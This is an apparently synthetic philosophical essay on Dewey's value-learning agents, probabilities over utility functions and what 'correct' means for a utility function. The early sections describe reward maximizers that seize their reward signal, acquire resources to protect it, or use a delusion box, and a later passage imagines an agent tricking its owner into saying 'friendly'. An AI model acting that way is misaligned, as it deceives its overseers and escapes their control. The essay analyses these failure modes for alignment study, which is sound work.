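# What the probability over utility functions means in value-learning agents

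## Agents that are uncertain about their own utility function

A value learner is an artificial agent, so far mostly theoretical, that considers many candidate goals at once. Its designer supplies a pool of utility functions, each of which scores every possible course of events, and a rule that assigns each function a probability based on what the agent has done and seen. The agent takes the action with the highest expected score across the pool. The design comes from Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), published in the proceedings of that year's AGI conference.

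Programming human values directly into a machine is hard, and a mistake could have very bad consequences. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, gives this as the reason Dewey and others suggested that agents learn values during their development, somewhat as children do. But an agent that is still learning has to act while it is unsure what would count as acting well. Dewey's answer is for the agent to assign probabilities to the candidate utility functions and act anyway. It is not obvious what these probabilities mean, because a probability ordinarily attaches to a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and a utility function is more like a very long table of scores than a claim.

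### Histories, utilities and expected utility

At each time step in these models, the agent acts and then receives an observation. Its interaction history is the full sequence of its actions and observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives an example with two actions, a and b, two possible observations, 0 and 1, and the history (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1). If the environment produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does, then the observations in that history have probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

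A utility function assigns a number to each history, with higher numbers for better histories. The agent calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each history that might follow by its probability given the action, then adding the results. For example, if an action has a 0.7 probability of leading to a history with utility 1, and otherwise leads to a history with utility 0, its expected utility is 0.7.

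The agent usually does not know which environment it is in, so it needs probabilities for that too. Hibbard represents each possible environment as a program and gives each program a prior, its weight before any observations. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, its weight after the observations, by multiplying each program's prior by the probability that the program would produce the history, then dividing by the total so that the posteriors sum to 1. Suppose the only alternative to the environment above produces 0 and 1 with equal probability. It gives the three observations a probability of 0.125, compared with 0.128 for the first environment. If the two programs had equal priors, the first program's posterior is 0.128 / 0.253, or about 0.51, barely above its prior of 0.5.

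Most of this literature builds on AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI's prior weight on an environment halves with each extra bit in the program that describes it, so simple environments start with most of the weight. Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal in a certain sense and that no computer can run it. Dewey keeps AIXI's general form but doesn't specify the prior over histories, requiring only that it be an appropriate distribution.

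### Dewey's three choice rules

Write h for a complete history, from the agent's first step to its last, and "past" for the part that has already happened. Dewey starts from reinforcement learning, where each observation includes a number r, the reward. The agent maximizes the total reward it expects from the current step k to the final step m:

Choose the action a that maximizes: the sum over h of P(h | past, a) × (rₖ + … + rₘ)

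Designers of a reward-maximizing agent don't have to write down the goal they have in mind. They give reward when they like what the agent does, and it learns how to get more. Dewey acknowledges this appeal but argues that it is misleading, because the agent's final goal is reward. The agent may learn that pleasing its designers is a good way to get reward, but it will do so only until it finds a better way, and a more intelligent agent is better at finding other ways. Dewey expects that even after seizing control of its reward signal, the agent would keep acquiring energy, space and freedom from interference so that nothing could cut the reward off.

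Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made a related argument in the same year with what they call a delusion box, a device that lets the agent rewrite its own observations. In Hibbard's calculation, p is the agent's probability that such a box exists, 1 is the maximum reward, and r is the average reward the agent can expect without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p, and leaving it alone is worth at most r × p + (1 − p). If r is 0.6, the agent is sure to prefer the box once p passes about 0.71, and exploring an environment that contains a box will push p towards 1. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. They also apply only to agents that choose actions by expected future reward, and not every system trained with rewards does this.

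Dewey's second rule replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function U over whole histories, which he calls an observation-utility function:

Choose the action a that maximizes: the sum over h of P(h | past, a) × U(h)

This fixes the first problem by letting the agent have a final goal other than reward. Under the first rule, the reward arrives from the environment as part of the observation, so the agent can go after whatever produces it. Under the second, the agent judges each possible future by its current U. Changing U would usually lead to futures that score badly by the current U, so the agent has no reason to change it. Calling U(h) a "reward" would not remove this difference, because the agent would still judge futures by its current U rather than by a number received from the environment.

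Tampering with the sensors is a harder case. Dewey replies that a properly designed U takes the reliability of the sensors into account, because the tampering would leave traces in the history and U would then assign little value to the pleasant observations that followed. This reply depends heavily on how U is designed. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose goal is a function of its observations alone would use the delusion box just as a reward maximizer would. Hibbard proposes one way to build a U that does better. His agent first infers a model of the environment from both its actions and its observations, then computes utility from the state of the model. This is roughly how he judges that his dogs are content in the kitchen when he can neither see nor hear them. He supports the proposal with two examples but no general proof, and the designer still has to describe the things that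 matter well enough for the agent to find them in a model it has not yet learned.

Research on the second rule continues. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function on interaction histories and prove that an optimal policy exists. Some programs in AIXI's prior stop making predictions after finitely many steps. If we interpret this as a chance of death, U must also assign values to histories that break off. Dewey avoids this complication by giving his agent a fixed lifespan. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the first action is safe and yields 1 at every step, while the second ends the interaction half of the time and otherwise yields 2. If each step counts half as much as the one before, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the other is worth 2/3. They also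 consider interpreting the missing probability as ignorance, which can require a different way of computing expected utility.

What the second rule gives up is the convenience of the first. Somebody must now write U in full before the agent takes its first step, which is the task that Armstrong describes as so hard. Dewey's third rule, the value learner, is meant to get the convenience back. The designer supplies a pool of candidate functions and a second probability distribution, P₂, which gives each candidate a probability in view of a history:

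Choose the action a that maximizes: the sum over h of P₁(h | past, a) × [the sum over U of U(h) × P₂(U | h)]

The inner sum values a single history by averaging the scores that the candidate utility functions give it, weighted by P₂. The outer sum, as before, averages over the histories that might follow the action. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that is bringing you a sandwich when you may be at home or at work. If the correct utility function is the one that favors delivery to wherever you are, learning your location should change which function the drone acts on.

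P₂ depends on the complete history h, not just on the past. When the agent considers a future in which it asks for and receives advice, it scores that future with the weights it would hold after hearing the advice. Dewey thinks this removes the agent's incentive to look for evidence that its goals are easy to achieve, because evidence about goals is not valuable in itself the way reward was. In a footnote, he adds that the agent cannot purposefully raise or lower the probability of any utility function if P₂ obeys the axioms of probability. Later work on agents that steer their own learning casts doubt on this claim.

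Dewey does not say what P₂ should be. He calls the choice of the distributions and the pool crucial and far from trivial, and leaves it to whoever builds the agent. In his abstract, he promises an agent that can learn any utility function, so long as its designers supply an idea of what constitutes evidence about that function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows one way to meet this condition. Its agent starts with a prior over a class of utility functions and updates it using the rewards it receives as evidence, so a chess-playing agent that does not yet know which positions are good can find out. Someone still has to decide that a reward counts as evidence about utility, and how strongly, and the agent could not learn this from the rewards themselves.

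### One dose of medicine

Suppose an agent in a hospital has one dose of medicine and two patients who need it, the sickest on the ward and the youngest. Its pool contains two utility functions. The sickest-first function assigns 1 to every history in which the sickest patient receives the dose and 0 to every other history. The youngest-first function does the same for the youngest. The prior is 0.5 for each function, so at the start treating either patient has an expected utility of 0.5, and the agent has no reason to prefer one.

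The agent then consults an ethicist. Its designer has specified the probability that she says "the sickest" as 0.9 if the sickest-first function is correct and 0.2 if the youngest-first function is correct. She does say "the sickest". Prior times likelihood is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the sickest-first function and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the youngest-first function. Dividing each by their total, 0.55, gives posteriors of about 0.82 and 0.18.

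If the dose is certain to reach whichever patient the agent picks, treating the sickest has an expected utility of 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 0 = 0.82 and treating the youngest has 0.18, so the agent treats the sickest. If the ethicist had said "the youngest" instead, the agent's probabilities would have shifted slightly more, to about 0.89 for the youngest-first function, because the ethicist gives that answer with probability 0.1 if the sickest-first function is correct and 0.8 if the youngest-first function is.

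Now suppose the sickest patient is in another building and the courier has a 0.6 probability of getting there. If he fails, the dose spoils and neither patient gets it. Sending it is then worth 0.6 × 0.82, or about 0.49, which is still more than the 0.18 from giving it to the youngest. The agent would keep the dose for the youngest only if the courier's probability of arriving fell below about 0.22. The calculation treats the 0.6 and the 0.82 alike, as numbers to multiply. The 0.6 is the probability that the courier arrives, which will be settled by evening, but it is much less clear what would settle the question that the 0.82 refers to.

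An ordinary probability of the first kind is easy to read as a credence, a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the study of credences and how they ought to change with evidence, and Skillful Reasoning's *Bayesian Confirmation Theory* defines a posterior as one's credence in a hypothesis just after learning something. If the 0.82 is a credence, it must be a credence in some hypothesis. The obvious candidate is the moral claim that the sickest patient ought to have the dose, but philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts.

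Moral realism, in its traditional, stricter sense, is the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) takes the common ground to be that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, with independence from human thought as a further commitment on some accounts. Moral anti-realism is the view that there are no such facts, and the encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes three ways of holding it. Noncognitivists think that moral judgments are not attempts to state truths, and are closer to expressions of approval or disapproval. Error theorists think that they are attempts to state truths but always fail, as an atheist thinks of claims about God. Non-objectivists accept moral facts but hold that they depend on us, in the way that a diamond's price depends on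 what people think it is worth.

The agent has computed a probability of 0.82, but we still have to say what it is the probability of. The ethicist's 0.9 and 0.2 do not help, because each is the probability of her answer *if* a certain function is correct, and "correct" is the word that needs explaining. LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, summarizes Dewey's agent as weighing utility functions by their Bayesian probabilities, which suggests that the agent has beliefs about something. Dewey himself commits to less. He asks for a distribution that assigns each function a probability given a history, but he does not say what fact would make one function the right one. A realist can suppose that it is a moral fact. An error theorist who read the probabilities that way would have to call both 0.82 and 0.18 much too high, although the agent would still deliver the dose.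 *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a value learner with a prior over possible worlds and "over correct sets of values conditional on possible worlds". This at least points to the missing proposition, C(u), the claim that utility function u is the correct one.

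## What it means to call a utility function correct

A later version of Dewey's rule includes the missing proposition. It appears in a note on value loading, another name for value learning, which LessWrong reposted from the wiki of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and credited entirely to Dewey. Armstrong explained the formula term by term in a 2012 post, *Cake, or death!*, and used it again in his 2015 paper:

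Choose the action a that maximizes: the sum over w of P(w | e, a) × [the sum over u of u(w) × P(C(u) | w)]

Here w is a possible world, a full account of what happens, including the agent's own future actions and events it never observes. The agent has seen evidence e, and P(w | e, a) is its probability of being in world w if it takes action a. As before, the inner sum is a weighted average of the candidates' scores, but the weight on each function is now the probability that it is correct if w is the actual world. Armstrong requires these probabilities to add up to 1 in every world, so the formula cannot represent the possibility that every function in the pool is wrong.

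The note's example is an AI that completely trusts its programmers. If u ranks giving cake above giving death, then P(C(u) | w) is 1 in a world where the programmers have said that cake is better, and 0 in a world where they have said the opposite. Dewey regards P(w | e, a) as mostly the familiar AI problem of predicting the world from evidence. The agent must also predict its own later actions, but he compares this to chess, where the result of a move also depends on later moves. The inner sum is harder, and he leaves open how to represent all the possible utility functions, add them together and define the probability that one is correct. He also asks what we are claiming about a utility function when we write C(u): "that it is true? believed by humans?"

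### Weights that depend on the world

In the 2011 rule, the weight of each utility function depends on the history, while in the newer rule it depends on the world. Many worlds can contain the same history, so to find the agent's current posterior for u, we multiply P(C(u) | w) by the probability that the agent is in w, for each world w, and add the results.

A posterior of 0.82 can therefore arise in different ways. The agent may give 0.82 of its probability to worlds where the sickest-first function is certainly correct, and the rest to worlds where it certainly isn't. Or the agent may know which world it is in, and P(C(u) | w) may be 0.82 in that world. Armstrong points out that his formula permits the second case, which he describes as moral uncertainty that remains after the agent has collected all the morally relevant information. But if C(u) were an ordinary fact about the world, a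 full account of the world would settle it, and it is hard to see what the remaining uncertainty would be about.

In a footnote, Armstrong remarks that Dewey's 2011 paper fails to distinguish between different worlds when the agent cannot observe the difference. This is often harmless. If every candidate function gives the same score to all the worlds that share a history, we can define P₂(u | h) as the average of P(C(u) | w) over those worlds and recover Dewey's rule exactly. The two rules can give different results when a function's score and its correctness both depend on something hidden from the agent.

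For example, suppose a donor has left a sealed letter that names one of two charities, North or South, with equal probability. The pool contains a North function, which assigns 1 to worlds where North receives the money and 0 to all others, and a South function that does the same for South. The correct function is the one for the charity named in the letter. The agent can send the money directly to North or give it to a clerk who has read the letter and will send the money to the named charity. The agent will never find out what the letter said or where the clerk sent the money.

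If the weights depend on the world, giving the money to the clerk is worth 1, because in each world the correct function assigns 1 to what happens. Sending the money to North is worth 0.5. The agent therefore gives the money to the clerk, and would still do so if he had a 40% chance of losing it.

If the weights depend on the history, the agent has only one history to evaluate when it uses the clerk, because it observes the same things whichever charity the letter names. This history ends with the money at North half the time, so its natural score is 0.5 under the North function, and likewise under the South function. Using the clerk is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as sending the money to North. If there is any chance that he will lose the money, the agent won't use him. Averaging over the worlds leaves out the fact that the clerk always sends the money to the charity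 that scores higher under the correct function.

Dewey could avoid this result, because he leaves open which utility functions are in the pool. His North function could score the history by the probability that North receives the money if the North function is correct. That probability is 1, so the two rules would agree. But the utility function would then combine a belief about how the clerk behaves with a judgment about which outcomes are good. Armstrong's version keeps the two separate, which makes it easier to ask what the probability of correctness refers to.

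### Evidence of correctness and correctness itself

In *Cake, or death!*, Armstrong describes C as the correctness of a utility function given whatever system of value learning we are using. He imagines an agent that is 99% certain that "murder is bad" is the correct morality, given that every programmer it asks tells it so. The example leaves open whether the programmers' answers are evidence of some further fact or are themselves what makes the function correct. The AI that completely trusts its programmers is just as ambiguous, because its probabilities of 1 and 0 are appropriate whether the programmers are infallible guides to something else or "correct" just means "what the programmers said".

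*Superintelligence 21* gives the example of an owner who keeps calling various actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might want to hear the word as often as possible. A value learner would treat the word as a clue about a hidden thing that it cares about, so tricking the owner into saying "friendly" would gain it nothing and would make the owner's words a worse clue. I think this is right only if C(u) is about the hidden thing. If the designer defines C(u) as "the owner calls the results of u friendly", the agent has reason to trick the owner, even though it is still a value learner by Dewey's definition.

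In the medicine example, the designer assumes that the ethicist can be wrong about which utility function is correct. If her answer were what made a utility function correct, the probabilities of her saying "the sickest" would be 1 and 0, but the designer set them to 0.9 and 0.2. So there must be something for her to be wrong about, or at least the agent must calculate as if there were.

### Can a moral realist do without C?

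Armstrong expects moral realists to object to the C. In his post, he writes that some would insist that P(u | w) makes sense directly, because we can deduce what ought to be from what is. In a footnote to the 2015 paper, he adds that a realist might even want to write P(u). Armstrong keeps the C because an agent could have any conceivable motivational structure, and so could ignore the true morality even if one existed. He calls his formula descriptive rather than normative. Elsewhere in the paper, he says he is not taking a realist position, and defines a "moral fact" as a fact that the agent's programming treats as relevant to its morality.

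He doesn't explain how P(u | w) and P(u) differ. The obvious interpretation is that P(u | w) suits a realist who thinks the correct utility function can vary between worlds, and P(u) suits one who thinks it is the same in all of them. But if we take P(u) literally, the agent cannot learn, because its weights are the same in every world and no evidence about which world it is in can change them. The agent in the hospital would still assign 0.5 to each function after listening to the ethicist.

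A realist could reply that the moral truth is the same in every world but the agent doesn't know it, and that the ethicist's answers are evidence about it. This seems reasonable, but then the weights must differ between worlds where she gives different answers, so they again depend on the world, as in P(u | w).

P(u | w) is also incomplete because a utility function is not a claim. "The probability of the sickest-first function" has to be short for something like "the probability that the sickest-first function is the true morality". A realist who writes P(u | w) therefore still relies on C(u), but has chosen one meaning for it and left it out of the notation.

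The realist may be making a stronger claim, that moral truth motivates by itself, without an extra term to connect it to action. To test this, consider three agents that each have a credence of 0.82 that sickest-first is the true morality and 0.18 that youngest-first is. The first follows the formula and treats the sickest patient. The second does the same calculation but picks the action with the *lowest* expected utility, so if it must treat one of the two patients, it treats the youngest. The third only wants a full medicine cupboard, so it keeps the dose.

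These agents agree completely about morality but behave differently because their designers gave them different instructions for using their credences. In Armstrong's formula, the instruction is to multiply each utility function's score by the probability that the function is correct, then maximize the total. Deleting the C doesn't change this instruction, so the link between fact and motivation remains but is easier to overlook. The C doesn't motivate the agent, but it is useful because it marks where the designer has to specify what counts as correct.

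Armstrong's argument relies on a form of the orthogonality thesis. *Superintelligence 9*, another set of notes on Bostrom's book, reports his version of the thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since very simple agents may be unable to entertain some goals, and an agent with desires about its own intelligence might alter that intelligence. Neither exception affects the three agents in the hospital, which only need to multiply, compare totals and count medicine.

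A more serious objection comes from moral rationalism, which Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes as roughly the view that pure intellect can direct us toward ethical goals. A rationalist might say that anyone who really believes an action is right has some motivation to do it, so the agent that minimizes expected utility doesn't have moral beliefs. Even if this is true, it only changes what we should call the agent's 0.82, and the agent would still treat the youngest patient. A bolder rationalist might predict that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover the moral truth and abandon its designer's rule. The formula would then no longer describe the agent, and the rationalist would not have explained what the probability in it means. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, instead expects a superintelligent machine to act as programmed, and worries that its designers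 may specify something that doesn't match what they intend.

All of this is compatible with moral realism. A realist can still define C(u) as "u is the true morality" and think that the agent with the full cupboard is doing something terrible. Armstrong's footnote makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because whether an agent might ignore the true morality has no bearing on whether there is one.

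### Bostrom's value criterion

Bostrom's version of the formula in *Superintelligence*, as Petersen presents it, replaces C(u) with v(u), and the agent assesses utility functions against a background "value criterion". The value of a world is the sum over u of u(w) × P(v(u) | w), where v(u) means that u satisfies the criterion or, in its most general form, that u is the correct target utility function. This is mathematically the same as Armstrong's inner sum, but it makes the designer's choice more visible, because "correct" may suggest a standard that already existed, whereas somebody plainly has to choose a criterion.

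In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent's goal is to maximize the realization of the values that Bostrom has written down and put in an envelope. The agent doesn't know what is in the envelope, but it can learn about Bostrom and guess what he would have written. P(v(u) | w) is the probability that the envelope in world w describes u. Petersen notes that such an agent would have little incentive to harm us while it was learning, because it would think it fairly likely that harming us violates the values in the envelope. But the envelope could contain terrible values, and the agent would then be *right* to assign them a high probability.

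*Superintelligence 21* lists other criteria from the book. In Bostrom's "Hail Mary" proposal, the criterion is whatever another AI elsewhere in the universe values. In a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, it is what a particular simulated person would report as his value function if he had a lot of computing power and could copy himself. Both criteria are descriptive, and an error theorist could accept that there is a fact about what satisfies them. A proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, is less clearly descriptive. In it, the designer tells the agent to care about whatever people refer to when they use a certain term. If the term is "morally right" and realists are correct about what it refers to, the designer has chosen a descriptive-sounding criterion that picks out a moral fact.

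Bostrom writes of this agent that "learning does not change the goal", only the agent's beliefs about it. Petersen uses this to question whether the agent learns its final values at all. He argues that an agent needs some standard for judging whether adjusting a goal in response to feedback was an improvement, and that this standard is its real final goal. For Bostrom's agent, the standard is the value criterion. Petersen adds that this pushes much of the original problem back a step, because someone now has to specify a criterion that is largely under our control and that a computer can draw inferences about.

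A commenter on Dewey's note pointed out that the formula's inner sum depends only on w, so it is "really just a complicatedly-written utility function". The commenter wanted to add the evidence e to the probability of correctness so that the agent could learn about its utility function. I doubt this is necessary, since a full account of a world already includes the evidence, and the agent learns by changing its mind about which world it is in. But the commenter is right that we could replace the whole pool with one utility function that assigns each world its weighted total, without changing the agent's choices. Armstrong notes that the agent doesn't need to store the functions separately if it can calculate or estimate their weighted sum.

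In the hospital example, once the ethicist has answered, an agent with no uncertainty about values could make the same choices as the value learner. It would act on a single utility function that assigns 0.82 to treating the sickest patient and 0.18 to treating the youngest. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether 0.82 is a degree of belief or a measure of how much the agent cares about treating the sickest patient.

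### Three readings of the 0.82

On the **moral-fact reading**, the posterior is the agent's credence about which utility function is morally true. The agent is 82% confident that the sickest-first function is. The ethicist's 0.9 is the probability that she would say "the sickest" if the sickest patient really ought to come first, so it measures how reliably her answers match the moral truth. The designer can't make the agent's credence more accurate by redefining a term, because its accuracy depends on a fact that the designer didn't choose.

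On the **stipulated-fact reading**, the posterior is the agent's credence about a descriptive fact that the designer has chosen to count as correctness. If the designer chose the hospital's written policy, the agent is 82% confident that the policy puts the sickest patient first, and anyone can check by reading it. The ethicist's 0.9 is the probability that she would report such a policy accurately, which the designer could estimate from her record. Armstrong's definition of a moral fact and Bostrom's envelope both fit this reading. An error theorist can accept the 0.82, but the policy might be bad, and the agent could become certain of its contents without learning anything about whether it is.

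On the **weighting reading**, the posterior is a set of weights produced by a rule, and there is no fact for those weights to be beliefs about. The designer picked 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and the rule turned them into 0.82 when the ethicist answered. The sickest-first function counts for 82% of the agent's decision, roughly as a final exam might count for 82% of a grade. We can ask whether that weight is sensible, but not whether it is true. Armstrong's 2015 paper also describes an agent that goes further in this direction. It swaps one utility function for another when it receives a signal, and it assigns neither a probability of being correct.

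Suppose the agent reads the hospital's policy and finds that it puts the youngest patient first. If the policy is the designer's chosen standard of correctness, the 0.82 drops to 0 and the agent treats the youngest. If the 0.82 is credence in a moral fact, the policy is only more evidence, because hospitals can be wrong about morality. Suppose a hospital would adopt this policy with probability 0.3 if sickest-first is the true morality and 0.6 if youngest-first is, regardless of what the ethicist has said. The agent's credence in sickest-first then falls to about 0.69, and it still treats the sickest. If the 0.82 is only a weight, it stays the same unless the designer's rule includes an instruction for handling hospital policies.

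## The posterior as credence in moral facts

One proposal in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* depends on the moral-fact reading. The designers would give an AI the goal of doing what is morally right and rely on its intelligence to find out what that is. C(u) would then mean that u is the true morality. The designers would not have to settle ethics first, and the AI could correct their moral mistakes instead of inheriting them. But Bostrom warns that we might not like the result. If the moral truth were that only pleasure matters, the AI might turn everything within reach, including us, into whatever material produces the most pleasure. He therefore also considers giving the AI a weaker goal, to do what humanity would want on reflection as long as that is morally permissible.

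An AI with either goal needs justified credences about morality. The hospital agent's 0.82 depends on the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 that its designer assigned to the ethicist's answer. If the 0.82 is a credence in a moral fact, the designer needs some reason to think that the ethicist detects moral truths that reliably.

### What counts as moral evidence

We can easily imagine observations that ought to change a moral opinion, but it is much harder to say how much they should change it. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) think it is a mistake to hold that lying is always wrong, whatever the consequences. They would take that view more seriously if all their intellectual peers came to accept it after long reflection, or if God announced it in a booming voice.

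Yeo's *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* compares moral evidence to a medical test. A doctor thinks a patient has a disease with probability 0.2. The test comes back positive for 90% of people with the disease and 30% of people without it, so a positive result raises the doctor's credence to 0.43. The doctor can check the 90% figure by testing people known to have the disease. An ethicist who assigns a probability of 0.9 to seeing some moral evidence if a moral claim is true can't check that number the same way, because nobody has a list of hard triage cases with the morally correct answers.

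An agent can trust an ethicist in more than one way. Vallinder (2018) explains in *Bayesian Variations* that an agent that defers to an expert adopts her credence as its own, so if she is 0.7 confident in a claim, the agent becomes 0.7 confident too. We can justify deferring to meteorologists by comparing their forecasts with the weather, but moral experts have little or no such record. Alternatively, the agent can treat the ethicist's testimony as ordinary evidence, which requires only that her asserting a claim make it more probable.

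This second standard is easier to defend, but it doesn't determine what the agent should do. Suppose the ethicist says "the sickest" with probability 0.6 if that is correct and 0.5 if it isn't. Her answer still counts as evidence, but the posterior is now only 0.55. If the sickest patient is in the other building and the courier has a 0.6 probability of arriving, sending the dose is worth 0.33 and giving it to the youngest is worth 0.45. With the original numbers, the agent would have sent it.

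Vallinder suggests that moral theories might have track records after all. Jeremy Bentham argued from utilitarianism for equal rights for women, for animal rights and against criminalizing homosexuality, when most people disagreed. Immanuel Kant thought that a husband possesses his wife much as he possesses an object, and that killing a child born out of wedlock is permissible. If we regard these as tests, Bentham's theory did better. Vallinder puts little weight on this, since the difference may come from the two men's temperaments, and a fair test would look at everything they wrote.

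A designer could test the ethicist in the same way, by asking her 100 questions that most people now regard as settled. A score of 90 would measure how often she agrees with present opinion. It would measure her grasp of moral truth only if present opinion is correct, and people a century ago would have assumed the same of their own opinions. A good score on questions about slavery would also be weak evidence about her judgment on triage, where thoughtful people still disagree.

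The agent might also learn something about where her answer came from. Yeo models how such discoveries affect our own intuitions. We start with a credence of 0.5 in a moral claim and assume that we would find it intuitive with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false, so having the intuition raises our credence to 0.9. Then someone offers a debunking story, for example that evolution gave us the intuition because it helped our ancestors reproduce. We now need the probability, given the story, that we would have the intuition if the claim is true, and the probability that we would have it if the claim is false. If these are equal, the intuition is no longer evidence.

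Suppose the ethicist trained at a school that teaches all its students to put the sickest first. If she would now say "the sickest" with probability 0.9 whichever function is correct, the agent's credence returns to 0.5. If her training only raised the probability that she says "the sickest" when that answer is wrong, from 0.2 to 0.6, the agent's credence falls to 0.6. Yeo concludes that a debunker can ask us to lower our confidence by some amount, but not to lower it below a fixed threshold such as 0.5. How much we should lower it also depends on how much weight we originally gave the intuition.

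Asking more people helps less than it seems to. If five ethicists all say "the sickest" and the agent treats their answers as independent, its credence rises above 0.999. If all five are repeating one textbook, their answers are worth no more than one ethicist's, and the credence should be 0.82. Evolution may likewise be a common source of everyone's moral intuitions. If it shaped them without regard to the moral truth, an agent that learns morality from human testimony could become extremely confident for bad reasons.

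*A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics* reports a different response to unreliable intuitions, which is to rely more on our priors. A few counterexamples would then be weak evidence against a theory that fits most of our intuitions. This may be good advice for people, but a value learner's prior comes from its designer, so relying more on it moves the problem from the likelihoods to the prior. Yeo treats a prior as a starting point that both sides in a dispute would grant. That works in an argument between philosophers, but the agent will act on its prior whether or not anyone has granted it.

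Evidence that farm animals suffer seems to count against eating them only if we also assume that it is wrong to eat animals that have suffered. *Can Moral Beliefs be Supported by Observation?* (2020) discusses the philosopher Sarah McGrath's argument that observation can support a moral claim more directly, without such an assumption. She starts from the Bayesian definition, under which an observation supports a claim if it makes the claim more probable.

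The definition is very permissive. If a designer assigned the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 to a pattern of tea leaves, the leaves would support the sickest-first function just as strongly as the ethicist does. The calculation contains no separate moral premise, but the likelihoods serve as one. Bayes' theorem carries their moral assumptions into the posterior but doesn't justify them, so a realist still has to defend them in some other way.

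The link between moral claims and observations also runs in both directions. Before asking the ethicist, the agent expects her to say "the sickest" with probability 0.55. If it became certain that the sickest-first function was correct, it would raise this to 0.9, using a moral belief to predict what a person will say. *Ethical Evidence* defends such inferences, which may look like wishful thinking, and argues that they follow from fairly uncontroversial assumptions about ethics. A designer who finds them unacceptable can't simply forbid them, because any joint distribution that makes the ethicist's answer evidence about morality also makes morality evidence about her answer.

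### Necessary truths and what the agent can rule out

Basic moral truths, if there are any, seem to hold in every possible world. Vallinder gives utilitarianism as an example. We use moral theories to work out what we ought to do in situations that never arise, so if utilitarianism is true in the actual world, it should also be true in those situations. The right action can still differ between worlds, since the sickest patient may be the youngest in one and the oldest in another. But a utility function accounts for such differences, so the same function would be correct in every world.

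This causes trouble if we identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, as philosophers often do. If the sickest-first function is correct in every possible world, then C(sickest-first) is the set of all worlds and must have probability 1, while C(youngest-first) is the empty set and must have probability 0. The agent's initial 0.5 would break the rules of probability. If we allow the 0.5 anyway and assign it to each function in every world, then P(u | w) equals P(u), and the agent again can't learn.

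Separating two senses of "possible" resolves the problem. A situation is metaphysically possible if things could have been that way. It is epistemically possible for an agent if, for all the agent knows, things are that way. The millionth decimal digit of pi could not have been different, but someone who has never looked it up can reasonably give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. If she then finds a 1 in a table she mostly trusts, she should become fairly confident that the digit is 1. She has learned a necessary truth from an observation, although nine of the possibilities she started with were never metaphysically possible.

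Vallinder makes room for such learning by replacing worlds with pairs, each consisting of a possible world and a moral theory. With two utility functions and two answers from the ethicist, the agent's initial credences look like this:

| | She says "the sickest" | She says "the youngest" |
|---|---|---|
| Sickest-first is correct | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Youngest-first is correct | 0.10 | 0.40 |

One of the rows is metaphysically impossible, but the agent keeps both because it can't tell which. When the ethicist says "the sickest", the agent discards the right-hand column and rescales the left-hand one, so 0.45 and 0.10 become 0.82 and 0.18. The correct utility function is the same whatever she answers, but her answer is evidence about which one it is, so P(u | w) differs from P(u).

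These pairs also explain the leftover uncertainty in Armstrong's formula. He allows P(C(u) | w) to be 0.82 even when w is a full account of the world, which makes sense if correctness is a moral fact but is puzzling if it is an ordinary fact about the world. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Alice, who can spend £20 on a meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria. She could know every relevant empirical fact about both options and still not know whether she is obliged to buy the nets.

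We should therefore read the ethicist's 0.2 as the probability that she says "the sickest" if it *turns out* that the youngest-first function is correct, not as an estimate of what she would have said if morality had been different. If morality could not have been different, that estimate is hard to make sense of, but the agent can still assign the probability, just as it can for a question about pi. Yeo likewise notes that Bayesian methods can describe rational confidence about morality even if moral truths are necessary.

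The same distinction answers an argument for making the agent certain of one moral theory. Certainty in the true morality is more accurate than a credence of 0.82 in every metaphysically possible world, but a designer who doesn't know which morality is true can't act on that fact. Vallinder therefore compares accuracy across the epistemic possibilities, including those in which the agent would be certain of the wrong theory.

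Appealing to what the agent knows creates a problem for idealized agents. The standard theory of probability requires certainty about every logical truth, so it can't represent someone who is unsure about a digit of pi. If pure reasoning can also establish the basic moral truths, as some rationalists think, an agent with unlimited computing power should be certain of them before it meets the ethicist. Its credence of 0.82 would be a sign that its reasoning was incomplete. A realist who wants even an ideal agent to learn morality by observation has to deny that reasoning alone can establish these truths.

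This is less of a worry for a real machine. Beckstead compares moral reasoning to the work of a student who tries examples to see whether every differentiable function is continuous. The answer is a necessary truth, yet her confidence changes as she works, roughly as if each example were evidence.

### When no utility function is correct

Armstrong's formula requires the probabilities of correctness to add up to 1 in every world, so some function in the pool must be correct. A realist has little reason to be so sure, because there may be no moral facts, the designer may have left out the true utility function, or the true morality may not be a utility function. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, argues that theories that distinguish merely permissible acts from acts that go beyond duty don't fit the framework of maximizing expected value.

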